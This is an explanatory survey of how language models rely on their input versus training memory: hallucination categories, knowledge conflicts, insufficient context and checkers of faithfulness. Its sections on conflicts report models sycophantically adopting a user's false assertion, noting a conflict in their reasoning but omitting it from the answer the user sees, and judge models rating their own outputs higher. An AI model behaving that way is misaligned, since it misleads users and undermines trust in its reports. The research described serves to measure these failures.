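# How to tell whether a language model has used its input appropriately

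## What does it mean for a text generator to use its input appropriately?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use language models to summarise reports, translate letters and answer questions about documents. In these tasks, the model's input, or context, consists of the source text, any documents fetched by a search, the user's request and the text written so far. The model also uses parametric knowledge, or memory, which is what it learned in training and can state without being given it in the input.

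A reader cannot tell from fluent text alone how the model used its input. A fluent summary may follow its source closely, misstate it, or not draw on it at all. Researchers try to find out in two broad ways. They compare the finished text with the input, or they measure inside the model how the input affected the text as the model generated it.

### Three questions about one memo

In an invented example, someone gives four language models an office memo and asks each for a one-sentence summary. The memo reads, "The budget meeting planned for Tuesday will take place on Thursday instead."

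One model writes "The budget meeting is now on Thursday", and would have written "Friday" if the memo had named Friday. Another writes "The budget meeting has moved from Thursday to Tuesday", which takes both days from the memo but reverses them. A third writes "The budget meeting is now on Thursday, in Room 4." The memo doesn't mention a room, but the firm does hold its budget meetings in Room 4, and the model's training data included old minutes that listed the room. The last model writes "The budget meeting is now on Thursday", and would have written the same sentence whatever day the memo named, because most budget meetings in its training data fell on a Thursday.

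The input supports a generated text if it gives sufficient grounds for what the text states. Anyone who has both can check this without knowing how the text was generated.

The input causally influenced the text if a different input would have led the model to write something else, or to write the same thing with a different probability. Comparing the memo with the summary cannot show whether it did, since two of the four models wrote the same sentence for different reasons.

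Should the input have influenced the text in that way? This depends on the task and on what the user wanted.

Support and influence can each be present or absent, which gives four cases.

| | The memo influenced the statement | The memo did not influence the statement |
|---|---|---|
| The memo supports the statement | Sound use: "now on Thursday", where a memo naming Friday would have led to "Friday" | Lucky guess: "now on Thursday", where any other memo would have led to "Thursday" as well |
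| The memo does not support the statement | Misreading: "moved from Thursday to Tuesday" | Addition from memory: "in Room 4", whether true or false |

A lucky guess is hard to detect because comparing the summary with the memo shows no error. The same guess would be wrong if the memo departed from custom, and people mostly write memos when something does. An answer can likewise match the document it cites without being based on it. Parts of the same summary can also fall into different categories. In the sentence about Room 4, the model may have used the memo properly for "Thursday" but supplied the room from memory, so a careful assessment has to check each statement, and sometimes each word.

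The table doesn't show what should have happened. When the input conflicts with the model's memory, how much the input should influence the output depends on the task. Suppose a memo gives a meeting date as "Thursday 13 June" in a year when 13 June is a Friday. A summary can repeat the date, because its job is to report the memo. An assistant that uses the memo to book a room without flagging the clash relies on the memo too much.

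### Distorting the source and adding to it

Much of the vocabulary for unsupported statements comes from research on summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted as a hallucination any part of a summary that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document did not count. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent terms or facts from the document, from extrinsic hallucinations, which add information that the document does not contain. In the memo example, the swapped days are an intrinsic hallucination and Room 4 is an extrinsic one.

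"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" takes its running example from a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system produced the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic because it combines Khan, London and the office of mayor, which are all in the article, in a way the article doesn't support. Another system produced "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because the first name has no basis in the article. Two summaries, one by a model and one by a BBC journalist, dated the election to 2016. The year is correct, but it is still an extrinsic hallucination because the article never mentions it.

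Two years later, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defined both types only by how the output relates to the source. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. The two papers' definitions agree on most cases, but the article doesn't establish whether Khan had ever been mayor, so an error that Maynez and colleagues called intrinsic looks extrinsic under the later definition. Counts of the two types from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

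To count hallucinated summaries, Maynez and colleagues randomly selected 500 BBC articles from a test set and collected five one-sentence summaries of each. Four came from automatic systems, and the fifth was the BBC journalist's introductory sentence. Three trained annotators marked any hallucinated words in each of the 2,500 summaries. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common.

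Even by that strict rule, between 73.1% and 79.3% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination. Between 63.3% and 71.5% had an extrinsic hallucination (an addition), and between 16.9% and 19.9% had an intrinsic one (a distortion). These rates are out of date, because the systems are from 2020 or earlier and their makers trained them only for this task, on sentences that often went beyond the article themselves.

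The journalists' sentences contained hallucinations 76.9% of the time, about as often as the machines' did, and 73.1% had an extrinsic one. The journalists did clearly better only on distortions, which appeared in 7.4% of their sentences. A journalist who writes "President Obama" above an article that never states his office has added something the article does not support, but nobody would call that a mistake.

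Annotators then checked whether the additions were true by comparing the systems' hallucinated summaries with the articles, Wikipedia and Google Search. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The best system started from a model pretrained on a large body of general text, and 26.9% of its summaries were free of hallucination, while another 7.8% contained additions that were unsupported but true. An addition counted as true only if all three annotators found it so, which may somewhat overstate the share of errors. The researchers didn't check the journalists' sentences because they presumed them factual. Still, a journalist's unsupported phrase usually reflected knowledge of the event, while a 2020 model's was usually invented.

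Doctors also include information that is missing from the source text. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two final-year medical students marked unsupported statements in 100 patient summaries by doctors and 100 by language models. Such statements are common in the doctors' summaries and usually aren't errors, because a doctor may include something that was never documented, is recorded in another part of the patient's record, or changed just before discharge. Whether a statement is unsupported depends on the input it is checked against, and the writer may have had more information than the annotator.

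Distortions sometimes outnumber additions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) analyzed 59 expert-confirmed hallucinations in answers about heart-disease guidelines. Of these, 42.4% got a numeric threshold wrong, 23.7% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10.2% were fabricated attributions. The 2020 study used too different a task and counting method for a comparison to show a trend. For a patient, a slightly wrong threshold from a real guideline may matter more than an obvious invention, and it is harder to spot.

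### When a true addition is a fault

Room 4 in the earlier example is the correct room, but readers take a summary as a report of its source. A reader who sees "in Room 4" will wrongly conclude that the memo announced a room, and may tell a colleague so. The reader also cannot confirm the detail from the memo, and so cannot tell this addition from one where the model filled in the wrong room. In an open conversation ("I have the budget meeting this week, is there anything I should know?"), the same detail is helpful and does not misreport anything.

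Ji and colleagues describe tolerance for hallucination as very low in summarisation and in turning tables of data into text, but higher in dialogue, especially open-ended dialogue, where a system should also keep the user engaged. They report that most translation researchers use the word "hallucination" only for output completely detached from the source sentence.

Maynez and colleagues acknowledged that, even within summarisation, researchers had reached no consensus on whether a model may add information that is not in its input. They argued that background knowledge can make a summary richer, as in a sports report that shows an understanding of the game, and that hallucinations are acceptable when they are factual and improve the summary.

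Some newer evaluations are much stricter than that of Maynez and colleagues (2020), who allowed whatever a reader could infer. Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, ranks models by their summaries of more than 7,700 articles, and its instruction to the models includes the words "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." For summaries of clinical notes, *AgenticSum* (2026) treats the source document as the sole ground truth. It tells the annotating model not to rely on clinical knowledge or plausible inference, and to label as hallucinated anything the document does not explicitly support. The same sentence can therefore pass under the 2020 rules and fail under these. A strict rule makes sense for a hospital record, where a reader needs to know what someone actually wrote down, but it makes less sense as a general definition of good summarising.

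With that proviso, Vectara's rates give a rough sense of how more recent models perform. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, has a rate of 3.3% of summaries, while several larger ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are above 10%. Vectara scores the summaries with its own detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes the same ranking, treats summarisation as a practical test for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for a question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers.

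*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of an answer that is true but still a fault. The input contains a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town, and the user asks where, according to the document, they took place. A model answers "Paris", which is true but wrong here because the user asked what the document says. *HalluLens* also describes the reverse, a false answer that is not a hallucination. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 that answer was false, but it matched everything the model had received, and *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination.

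Bang and colleagues wanted to separate hallucination from factuality, meaning correctness about the world, and in doing so they redefined the older terms. They call a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic if the supplied input contradicts it or fails to support it. Room 4, extrinsic in the 2020 sense, would then seem to be intrinsic, since the training data support it and the memo does not. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) also ties "extrinsic" to the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) attributes the shift to the move from specific tasks, which always came with a source, to open-ended generation, which often has none, and notes that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. Anyone who reads that a method "detects extrinsic hallucinations" needs to find out first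 whether its designers compared the output with a document or with what the model had learned.

Keeping to a document and being right about the world are also separate abilities in practice. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored fifteen models on both, using other models as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate at grounding long answers in a supplied document, at 74.2%, and scored 63.2% on factual questions from memory. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did much better from memory, at 76.4%, but worse with the document, at 69.0%, a drop larger than the margins of error. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% from memory and 36.2% with the document. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the scores suggest that a model that has learned more will not necessarily stay closer to its input.

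### Checking the text or looking inside the model

In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) wrote that summaries and similar texts are sound only if the model uses its input appropriately. They described two ways to check this. Researchers traditionally did so post hoc, using trained models to examine the finished text. One common kind is the entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. More recent work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, instead uses internal properties of the model that writes the text to estimate how the input influences its predictions. Sarti and colleagues classed their own method, which traces words of a translation back to words of its context, as an example of this intrinsic approach.

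Post-hoc verification checks whether the input supports the output, while intrinsic measurement checks whether the input influenced it. A flawless verifier would still pass the lucky guess, and a flawless measure of influence would still score the swapped days highly, because the memo shaped that sentence too. Neither would settle whether the model should have mentioned Room 4. An intermediate method is to change the input and see whether the output changes. This tests influence without access to the model's internals, provided one can run the model again.

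A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a next-token probability, which is how likely that token is to come next given the input and everything written so far. A selection rule then picks one token, and the process repeats.

These probabilities already yield a simple measure of influence. Among the measures that Sarti and colleagues consider is the difference

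P(token | request, text so far, context) − P(token | request, text so far),

which compares the probability of the same token with the context present and with the context removed. To invent some figures: if "Thursday" has a probability of 0.90 with the memo and 0.25 without it, the memo added 0.65. If memory alone already gave "Thursday" 0.97, the memo can add at most 0.03, however well the model used it. A small difference is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that the model ignored the memo, or that the memo had little left to change.

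A language model turns its input into probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Most layers of current models contain several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens available at that point and carries information from them to that token, more from those with larger weights. A gradient is the rate at which a result, such as the probability of "Thursday", changes in response to a very small change in one of the numbers that feed into it, such as an entry in the representation of a word in the memo.

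### Two meanings of "faithful"

Sarti and colleagues explain in a footnote that they chose the word "appropriate" over "faithfulness" because interpretability researchers use the latter ambiguously. In the wider literature, "faithfulness" has two established meanings, one for each of the two approaches just described.

Ji and colleagues use "faithfulness" to describe how generated text relates to its source. Text is faithful if it stays consistent with the provided source and truthful to it, and hallucination is the opposite. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the word for how accurately an explanation of a model's prediction reflects the reasoning process that produced it.

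The memo example shows how the two kinds of faithfulness differ. The lucky guess is faithful to the source. But if the program also highlighted "Thursday" in the memo to explain where the word came from, that explanation would be unfaithful to the computation, because the program didn't use the memo. The summary with the swapped days is unfaithful to its source, but highlighting the two days might accurately show what the model used.

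A highlight on "Thursday" would also convince most people. Jacovi and Goldberg call this quality plausibility and distinguish it from faithfulness. They warn that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right does not help, because human judgement measures plausibility. People who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful would not need the explanation.

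*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many researchers still confuse the two meanings of faithfulness, and proposes calling them input faithfulness and reasoning faithfulness. Reasoning faithfulness is harder to establish because no one can directly observe a model's decision process and compare an explanation with it. Researchers instead use proxies, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the prediction changes. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

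## When should a model follow its input rather than what it learned in training?

An influence score cannot show whether a model was right to rely on its input. Suppose a shop puts its current price list into a model's input, and a customer asks what a kettle costs. The list gives £34, but the model learned an old price of £29 in training. Adding the list raises the probability of "£34" from 0.02 to 0.95. Now suppose the same model answers a medical question from a web page that somebody has edited to give a dangerous dose of a painkiller. Adding the page also raises the probability of the false dose from 0.02 to 0.95. The influence score, measured as the rise in probability, is 0.93 in both cases, and the input supports both answers, but only the kettle price is correct.

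Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when a model's input contradicts what the model learned in training. To score how a model handles one, they first have to decide what it should have done, and their standards differ.

### What the answer depends on

Sometimes the instructions determine which source a model should follow. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) built five kinds of task around the same contradictions between a passage and what a model had learned. In three of them, the model has to copy a sentence from the passage, answer from the passage in its own words, or ignore the passage and answer from memory. In the other two, one of which imitates RAG, a good answer gives both sides and explains the contradiction. For example, a model may have learned that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, while the passage attributes them to the gravity of Mars. "Gravity"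 is then correct if the user wants the passage's account but incorrect if the user wants the model's own.

Many users give no such instruction, in which case the source's authority matters. A shop's price list settles what the shop charges, because the shop sets its prices, but it is weak evidence that a kettle on the list is safe. A document's appearance is a poor guide to its authority, since a language model can make any claim look authoritative. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite false claims as social-media posts, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers.

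Whether a model should follow its input depends partly on how secure its own knowledge is. A fact that appeared thousands of times in the training data is usually reliable, unless it is the kind that changes. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of Argentina, the men's football world champions from 2022 until the final of 2026. A model trained before that final may have a very strong memory of Argentina as champions and still be wrong about who holds the title now.

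The input must also be relevant and contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an input as sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. This definition does not require the correct answer, so it can be applied while a system is running. For the same reason, a sufficient text can be false. The edited page about painkillers contains enough for a model to answer from, but that does not settle whether the model should follow it.

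### Four standards and where they fail

The simplest standard is that a model should always follow the supplied text. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) applies this standard to passages in which a random name replaces the correct answer, and counts a model as accurate if it gives the substituted name instead of the one it learned in training. This suits summaries, translations and questions about what a document says. It also has a practical advantage in other tasks, because people can correct the documents they maintain, while a model can't identify which parts of what it learned are out of date. The standard fails when the user will act on the answer as true. For example, Luo and colleagues describe using a model to draft an official leaflet. If the model follows a false document, the leaflet will give the public false information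 in an institution's name.

A model could instead weigh the text against its memory and any other documents. Suppose that, for some type of question, memory is right 90% of the time and fetched documents are right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Only memory is right for 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of questions, and only the document is right for 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. If the two disagree and one of them is right, it is therefore nearly four times as likely to be memory. For facts that change often, memory might be right only half the time. The figures are then 15% and 35%, so the model should favor the document. Weighing sources this way is the best policy for open questions about the world, provided the model can estimate reasonably well how reliable each source is, which is difficult. It is a bad policy for translation, because correcting a false sentence in the source text mistranslates it.

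Reporting the conflict leaves the decision to someone who may be able to check. Sometimes it is also the only complete answer. *Who's Who* (2024) asks about people or things that share a name, each with its own Wikipedia passage, so several answers are correct and a model that picks one leaves out the others. But a program that expects a single number can't use an answer that gives two, and when one source is plainly wrong, a neutral report makes a settled fact look disputed. In that case, Luo and colleagues want the model to flag the false claim, correct it, make clear what came from the document and what from the model, and enable the reader to verify the claim.

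The remaining option is to decline to answer. Joren and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that answers correctly when it can and otherwise abstains. Abstaining is clearly right when a user asks for a drug dose that is not in the documents and that the model does not reliably remember. But a model that declined to summarize a false article would be useless to a fact-checker, who wants the summary because the article is false.

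A model can combine these standards. If a source gives the date "Thursday 13 June" but the 13th is a Friday, a summariser can repeat the date as written and add a note outside the summary that the 13th is a Friday. That seems better than correcting or repeating the date without comment, and it adds only one sentence.

### Which source models follow

The early experiments found models that ignored the text in front of them. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer was a name, date or number and replaced that answer throughout the accompanying passage. In one passage the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany, and the question was whom the US fought in the First World War. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and computed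 a memorisation ratio,

M = (share of original answers) / (share of original answers + share of substituted answers).

A model trained on a general set of questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. On questions like those in the training data, this ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as model size increased from 60 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 11 billion.

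Longpre and colleagues then added altered passages to the training data, which cut the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered questions also rose, by 7.1 percentage points where the answers had not appeared in training and by 4.4 points on the news questions. This is good evidence for the always-follow standard, at least for models of that period, because learning to trust altered passages also helped the models use unaltered ones. The researchers made an exception for their nonsensical substitutions, such as a passage in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven, which they accepted a model may have good reason to doubt.

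Even the less absurd substitutions often left signs that the text had been altered. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, cite an altered sentence that calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. They instead had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting each false answer, and used an entailment model to check that it did. With these passages, the models largely stopped rejecting input that contradicted their remembered answers. When GPT-4 saw two passages against its remembered answer and none in favour, it kept that answer in only 8.9% of the cases where it chose a side, and ChatGPT in 3.7%. With one passage on each side, the figures rose to 65.4% and 43.0%.

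Xie and colleagues call this a confirmation bias. It isn't necessarily a bias, because a model that weighs its evidence should lean towards an answer that both its memory and a passage support. In this experiment, though, the remembered answers included wrong ones, and GPT-4's memory didn't deserve much weight, since without any passage it had got 48.7% of the questions about named entities wrong.

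In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026), an independent researcher, proposes that such results conflict because the experiments put models in three different situations. In the single-source regime, the model sees one document and nothing prompts it to recall its own answer, so the document's coherence matters most. In the competitive regime, both the document and the model's own answer can influence the output, and how well the model knows the fact matters most. In the task regime, the instructions name the source to use, and they can override everything else.

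The experiments used 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, divided into three equal groups by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question, Jeripity Venkata wrote a sentence giving a false answer of the right type, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." In the single-source test, this sentence preceded the question. In the main competitive test, the model first answered the question unaided. The user then said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. For the task regime, 100 of the questions came with an instruction to use either the document alone or the model's own knowledge.

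The table gives the percentage of replies that adopted the false answer.

| Model | False sentence alone: obscure / famous subjects | After the model's own answer: obscure / famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge: all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 / 98.7 | 95.3 / 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 94.6 / 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 / 97.3 | 96.0 / 94.5 | 11.8 |
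| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 / 72.0 | 84.6 / 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 / 94.0 | 64.4 / 43.4 | 70.8 |

When told to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer essentially every time.

In the competitive regime, the odds of following the false sentence fell by 31–40%, depending on the model, for each unit of log popularity. If the logarithm is natural, one unit corresponds to about 2.7 times as many page views. A model that follows the sentence 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 (90% divided by 10%). Reducing those odds by 35% gives 5.85 to 1, so the model would follow the sentence about 85% of the time for a subject with 2.7 times the views. Gemini's estimated fall is the steepest but also the least certain. Its rates for obscure and famous subjects are nearly the same, and the difference isn't statistically significant in some alternative analyses.

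The framework is useful, but the experiment doesn't isolate memory as cleanly as the names of the regimes suggest. Saying that a new source disagrees alerts the model to a conflict, which the single-source prompt doesn't do. The instruction to use its own knowledge also warned the model that the document might contain errors. And the models initially answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so many of the "own answers" they gave up were wrong.

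Instructions had less effect in Sun and colleagues' tests than in Jeripity Venkata's. On tasks that called for the model's own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was far-fetched. When told to rely on the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower with far-fetched passages than with ones that agreed with its knowledge. Stronger or weaker wording changed the scores but not the pattern. A full passage is probably harder to dismiss than Jeripity Venkata's single sentence, and the lack of a warning about errors may also matter. Telling a model to use its own knowledge is therefore not a reliable defence against a well-written falsehood.

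Fouilhé and colleagues tested how far these findings generalise, using 31 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Their basic prompt was "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", with other countries and capitals substituted. Larger models did tend to give the remembered answer more often. Seventeen of the 31 models also gave it more often for countries that are mentioned more frequently, but the largest model, Qwen3-32B, did not. Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer.

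The wording of the question mattered more than any of these. Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0% of the time with the basic prompt and 95% when the question became an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". All the models received raw text without the usual chat formatting, so a chatbot's answers may vary less with wording. Still, a test with a single prompt is weak evidence of whether a model follows its input in general.

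### Do models mention the conflict?

Most of these experiments record only which answer the model gave. Luo and colleagues also checked whether the model told the user that something was wrong. They began with exam-style questions in health, psychology and economics, and kept 86 that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. This avoids testing models on facts they hadn't learned. A language model then wrote documents arguing for a wrong answer. In the first test, the researchers gave the models these documents with multiple-choice questions, alongside two existing sets of conflicts, and asked for a short justification with each answer.

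Only about a third of the justifications flagged the conflict, although every prompt contained one. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models flagged them least often. Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning (the text a model writes before its answer, which chat services often hide) but left it out of the justification. Luo and colleagues liken this to findings that reasoning models don't always mention the information that shaped their answers.

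They then embedded the documents in realistic requests, some for private use, such as updating personal notes, and some for official publication. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, especially when the stakes were high, but was less likely to flag the problem when it did comply. The other three models complied about equally often whether the stakes were high or low.

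The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Users need more help with the plausible ones, since they can spot an absurd claim themselves. The exact rates are uncertain because the models rated the documents' plausibility themselves and another language model judged their replies. The models also occasionally flagged documents by mistake when these were written to support the correct answer.

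### Input that does not contain the answer

Many documents neither support nor contradict what the model knows, because they don't answer the question. This is common even in test sets built for answering from documents. Joren and colleagues found that 55.4% of the questions they sampled from one such set, Musique, came with text that had too little information to answer them. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether the text was sufficient, and its labels agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 cases chosen to be difficult.

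Three models from 2024 abstained less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, since the documents make more questions answerable. But the models also gave wrong answers to many questions whose documents were insufficient, and Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident.

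Refusing whenever the text is insufficient would be a crude remedy, because the leading models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly in those cases. Joren and colleagues attributed most of this to the models answering from memory. Other correct answers came from yes-or-no guesses or from documents that filled one gap in the model's knowledge. Whether these answers count as successes again depends on the task. If the user asked what the documents establish, answering correctly from memory is the same mistake as adding Room 4 to the memo.

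For systems that may use memory, Joren and colleagues trained a small separate classifier to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its confidence. The operator can set how cautious the system is about answering, making it stricter for medicine than for casual use. Among the answers the system gave, this raised the share that were correct by 2–10%. Training a model directly to reply "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

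Irrelevant text can make a model's answers worse. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT questions it had already answered from memory, each with one passage on an unrelated subject. It repeated its earlier answer only 9.8% of the time, chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time, and took an answer from the irrelevant passage the other 18.2% of the time. Llama2-7B, a much smaller model, took its answer from the irrelevant passage 92.4% of the time. Taking an answer from that passage is wrong whether or not the model may use its memory, while choosing "uncertain" is correct if the model may use only the passage and unnecessary if it may also use its memory.

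Irrelevant text still distracts newer models, though the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement about a capital and the question. This raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, an older model, but lowered it by 28.2 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 in one version of Ministral 3. Plant cells have no bearing on any country's capital, so the text should have changed nothing. A measure of influence would correctly find that the input strongly affected the answers in these cases, even though that influence was plainly inappropriate.

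### A user's mistaken opinion

The user's words are part of the input and should affect the reply. If a user writes that antibiotics cured their flu, the model should address that belief by explaining that antibiotics don't act on viruses. The user is the authority on some matters, such as what they want or which day suits them, but a claim about medicine or film history isn't true just because the user believes it. A model that changes its answer merely to agree is being sycophantic. Citing earlier work, Sun and colleagues note that models asked to confirm a statement often agree with whatever the user asserts. They therefore counted something as a model's belief only if the model kept to it across several wordings and rejected the alternative.

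Jeripity Venkata's competitive test comes close to measuring how often a user's bare assertion changes a model's answer, because the user's message states the false claim without any supporting document or argument. Even for the most famous third of subjects, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 71.0% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94.5%. The message attributes the claim to a new source, which gives it somewhat more weight than an opinion, and some of the models' first answers were already wrong. But one unsupported sentence is very little evidence against a well-known fact. If a user insists that someone else directed *The Dark Knight*, the model can acknowledge the disagreement and ask where the claim comes from, but it should still answer Christopher Nolan.

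## How is a finished text checked against its input, and how often is the check wrong?

In most of those experiments, the researchers had written or altered the passages themselves, so they could tell which answers came from the passages. Someone checking an ordinary summary has to compare it with its source, and will probably want a program, called a checker, to do this for more than a few pages.

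### From two texts to a score

Most checkers take some or all of four steps: splitting the text into claims, finding the passage of the input that bears on each claim, judging whether the passage supports the claim, and combining the judgments into a score.

Suppose a folder contains a memo that moves the budget meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, and a notice that the canteen will close early on Thursday. A model writes, "The budget meeting is now on Thursday, in Room 4." A checker splits this sentence into two claims, "The budget meeting is on Thursday" and "The budget meeting is in Room 4", and searches the folder for evidence on each. It should pick the memo for both. A search that only counted shared words might pick the canteen notice for the first. The memo supports the first claim but doesn't mention a room, so the second claim is unsupported.

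*HalluScan* (2026) combines such verdicts by taking the share of claims that pass,

score = (number of supported claims) / (number of claims),

which gives 1/2 here. A checker that judges whole sentences gives 0, because the only sentence contains something the memo doesn't support. If the model adds a second sentence, "It was planned for Tuesday", the claim-level score rises to 2/3 and the sentence-level score to 1/2. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, also apply a stricter rule, under which a response passes only if every claim in it does. By that rule the two-sentence summary still fails.

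The claim-level score is more useful to an editor who wants to know how much needs fixing, but a reader who wants to rely on the whole answer needs the strict rule, under which every claim must be supported. Long answers often fail it. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 20 claims has only a 36% chance of passing (0.95^20).

Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026), in *Wyvern*, built claim checking into a system that writes technical reports from web pages. One language model splits each paragraph into atomic claims, which are meant to be too small to be only partly right. A second compares each claim with summaries of the sources that the paragraph cites. If the summaries don't seem to support the claim, the second model checks the sources' full text, and a claim that fails again goes to a third model, which corrects or deletes it. Starting with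 the summaries saves a lot of reading, but a language model wrote them too, so a claim that repeats a mistake from a summary can pass without being compared with the source.

Splitting can also lose part of the meaning. "The meeting moved because the finance director was ill" might become "The meeting moved" and "The finance director was ill". A source could support both without giving any reason for the move.

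### What the different checkers compare

The automatic checkers of 2020 to 2022 are now mostly of historical interest. FactCC (Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) was a classifier that labelled a summary sentence as consistent or inconsistent with its source. Its inconsistent training examples were generated automatically, for instance by swapping names or numbers in correct sentences, and these errors may not resemble those of a real summariser.

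FEQA (Durmus and colleagues, 2020) and a similar method called QAGS instead generated questions from the summary and checked whether the source gave the same answers. For the summary that moves the meeting "from Thursday to Tuesday", one question might be "What day is the meeting now?" The summary's answer is Tuesday and the memo's is Thursday, which exposes the error. The method depends on a program asking the right question and answering it correctly from both texts.

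Goyal and Durrett (2021) used a model to check whether the source entailed each dependency arc in a sentence. A dependency arc is a grammatical link between two words. In the same faulty summary, the source supports the link between "budget" and "meeting" but not the one between "moved" and "Tuesday", so a checker of this kind can point to the words that are wrong.

Entailment models can judge a claim against the source, but they are trained largely on pairs of short sentences, which are a poor match for a whole article. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes how SummaC dealt with this mismatch in 2022 by comparing the texts sentence by sentence, and how TRUE, from the same year, put several datasets into a common format so that researchers could compare checkers. Translations need another kind of comparison, such as a similarity score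 that works across languages.

Two kinds of checker have largely replaced these. One is a small language model trained to judge whether the input supports the text, such as MiniCheck (2024), which was trained partly on examples written by a larger model. The other is a general language model that is given both texts and instructed to judge them. Atasoy and colleagues, for example, instructed their judge models to explain their decision and copy out the first unsupported words, or write "none" if there were none.

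General models need less preparation, but they can be expensive because a checker may have to run once for every sentence. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which introduces LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for checkers, estimated that checking a response with GPT-4 could easily cost over ten times as much as writing it. Running the benchmark cost up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model. Prices have changed since then, but checking a response still takes the same number of calls.

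Judges may also favour their own writing. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, so the leaderboard combines several judges.

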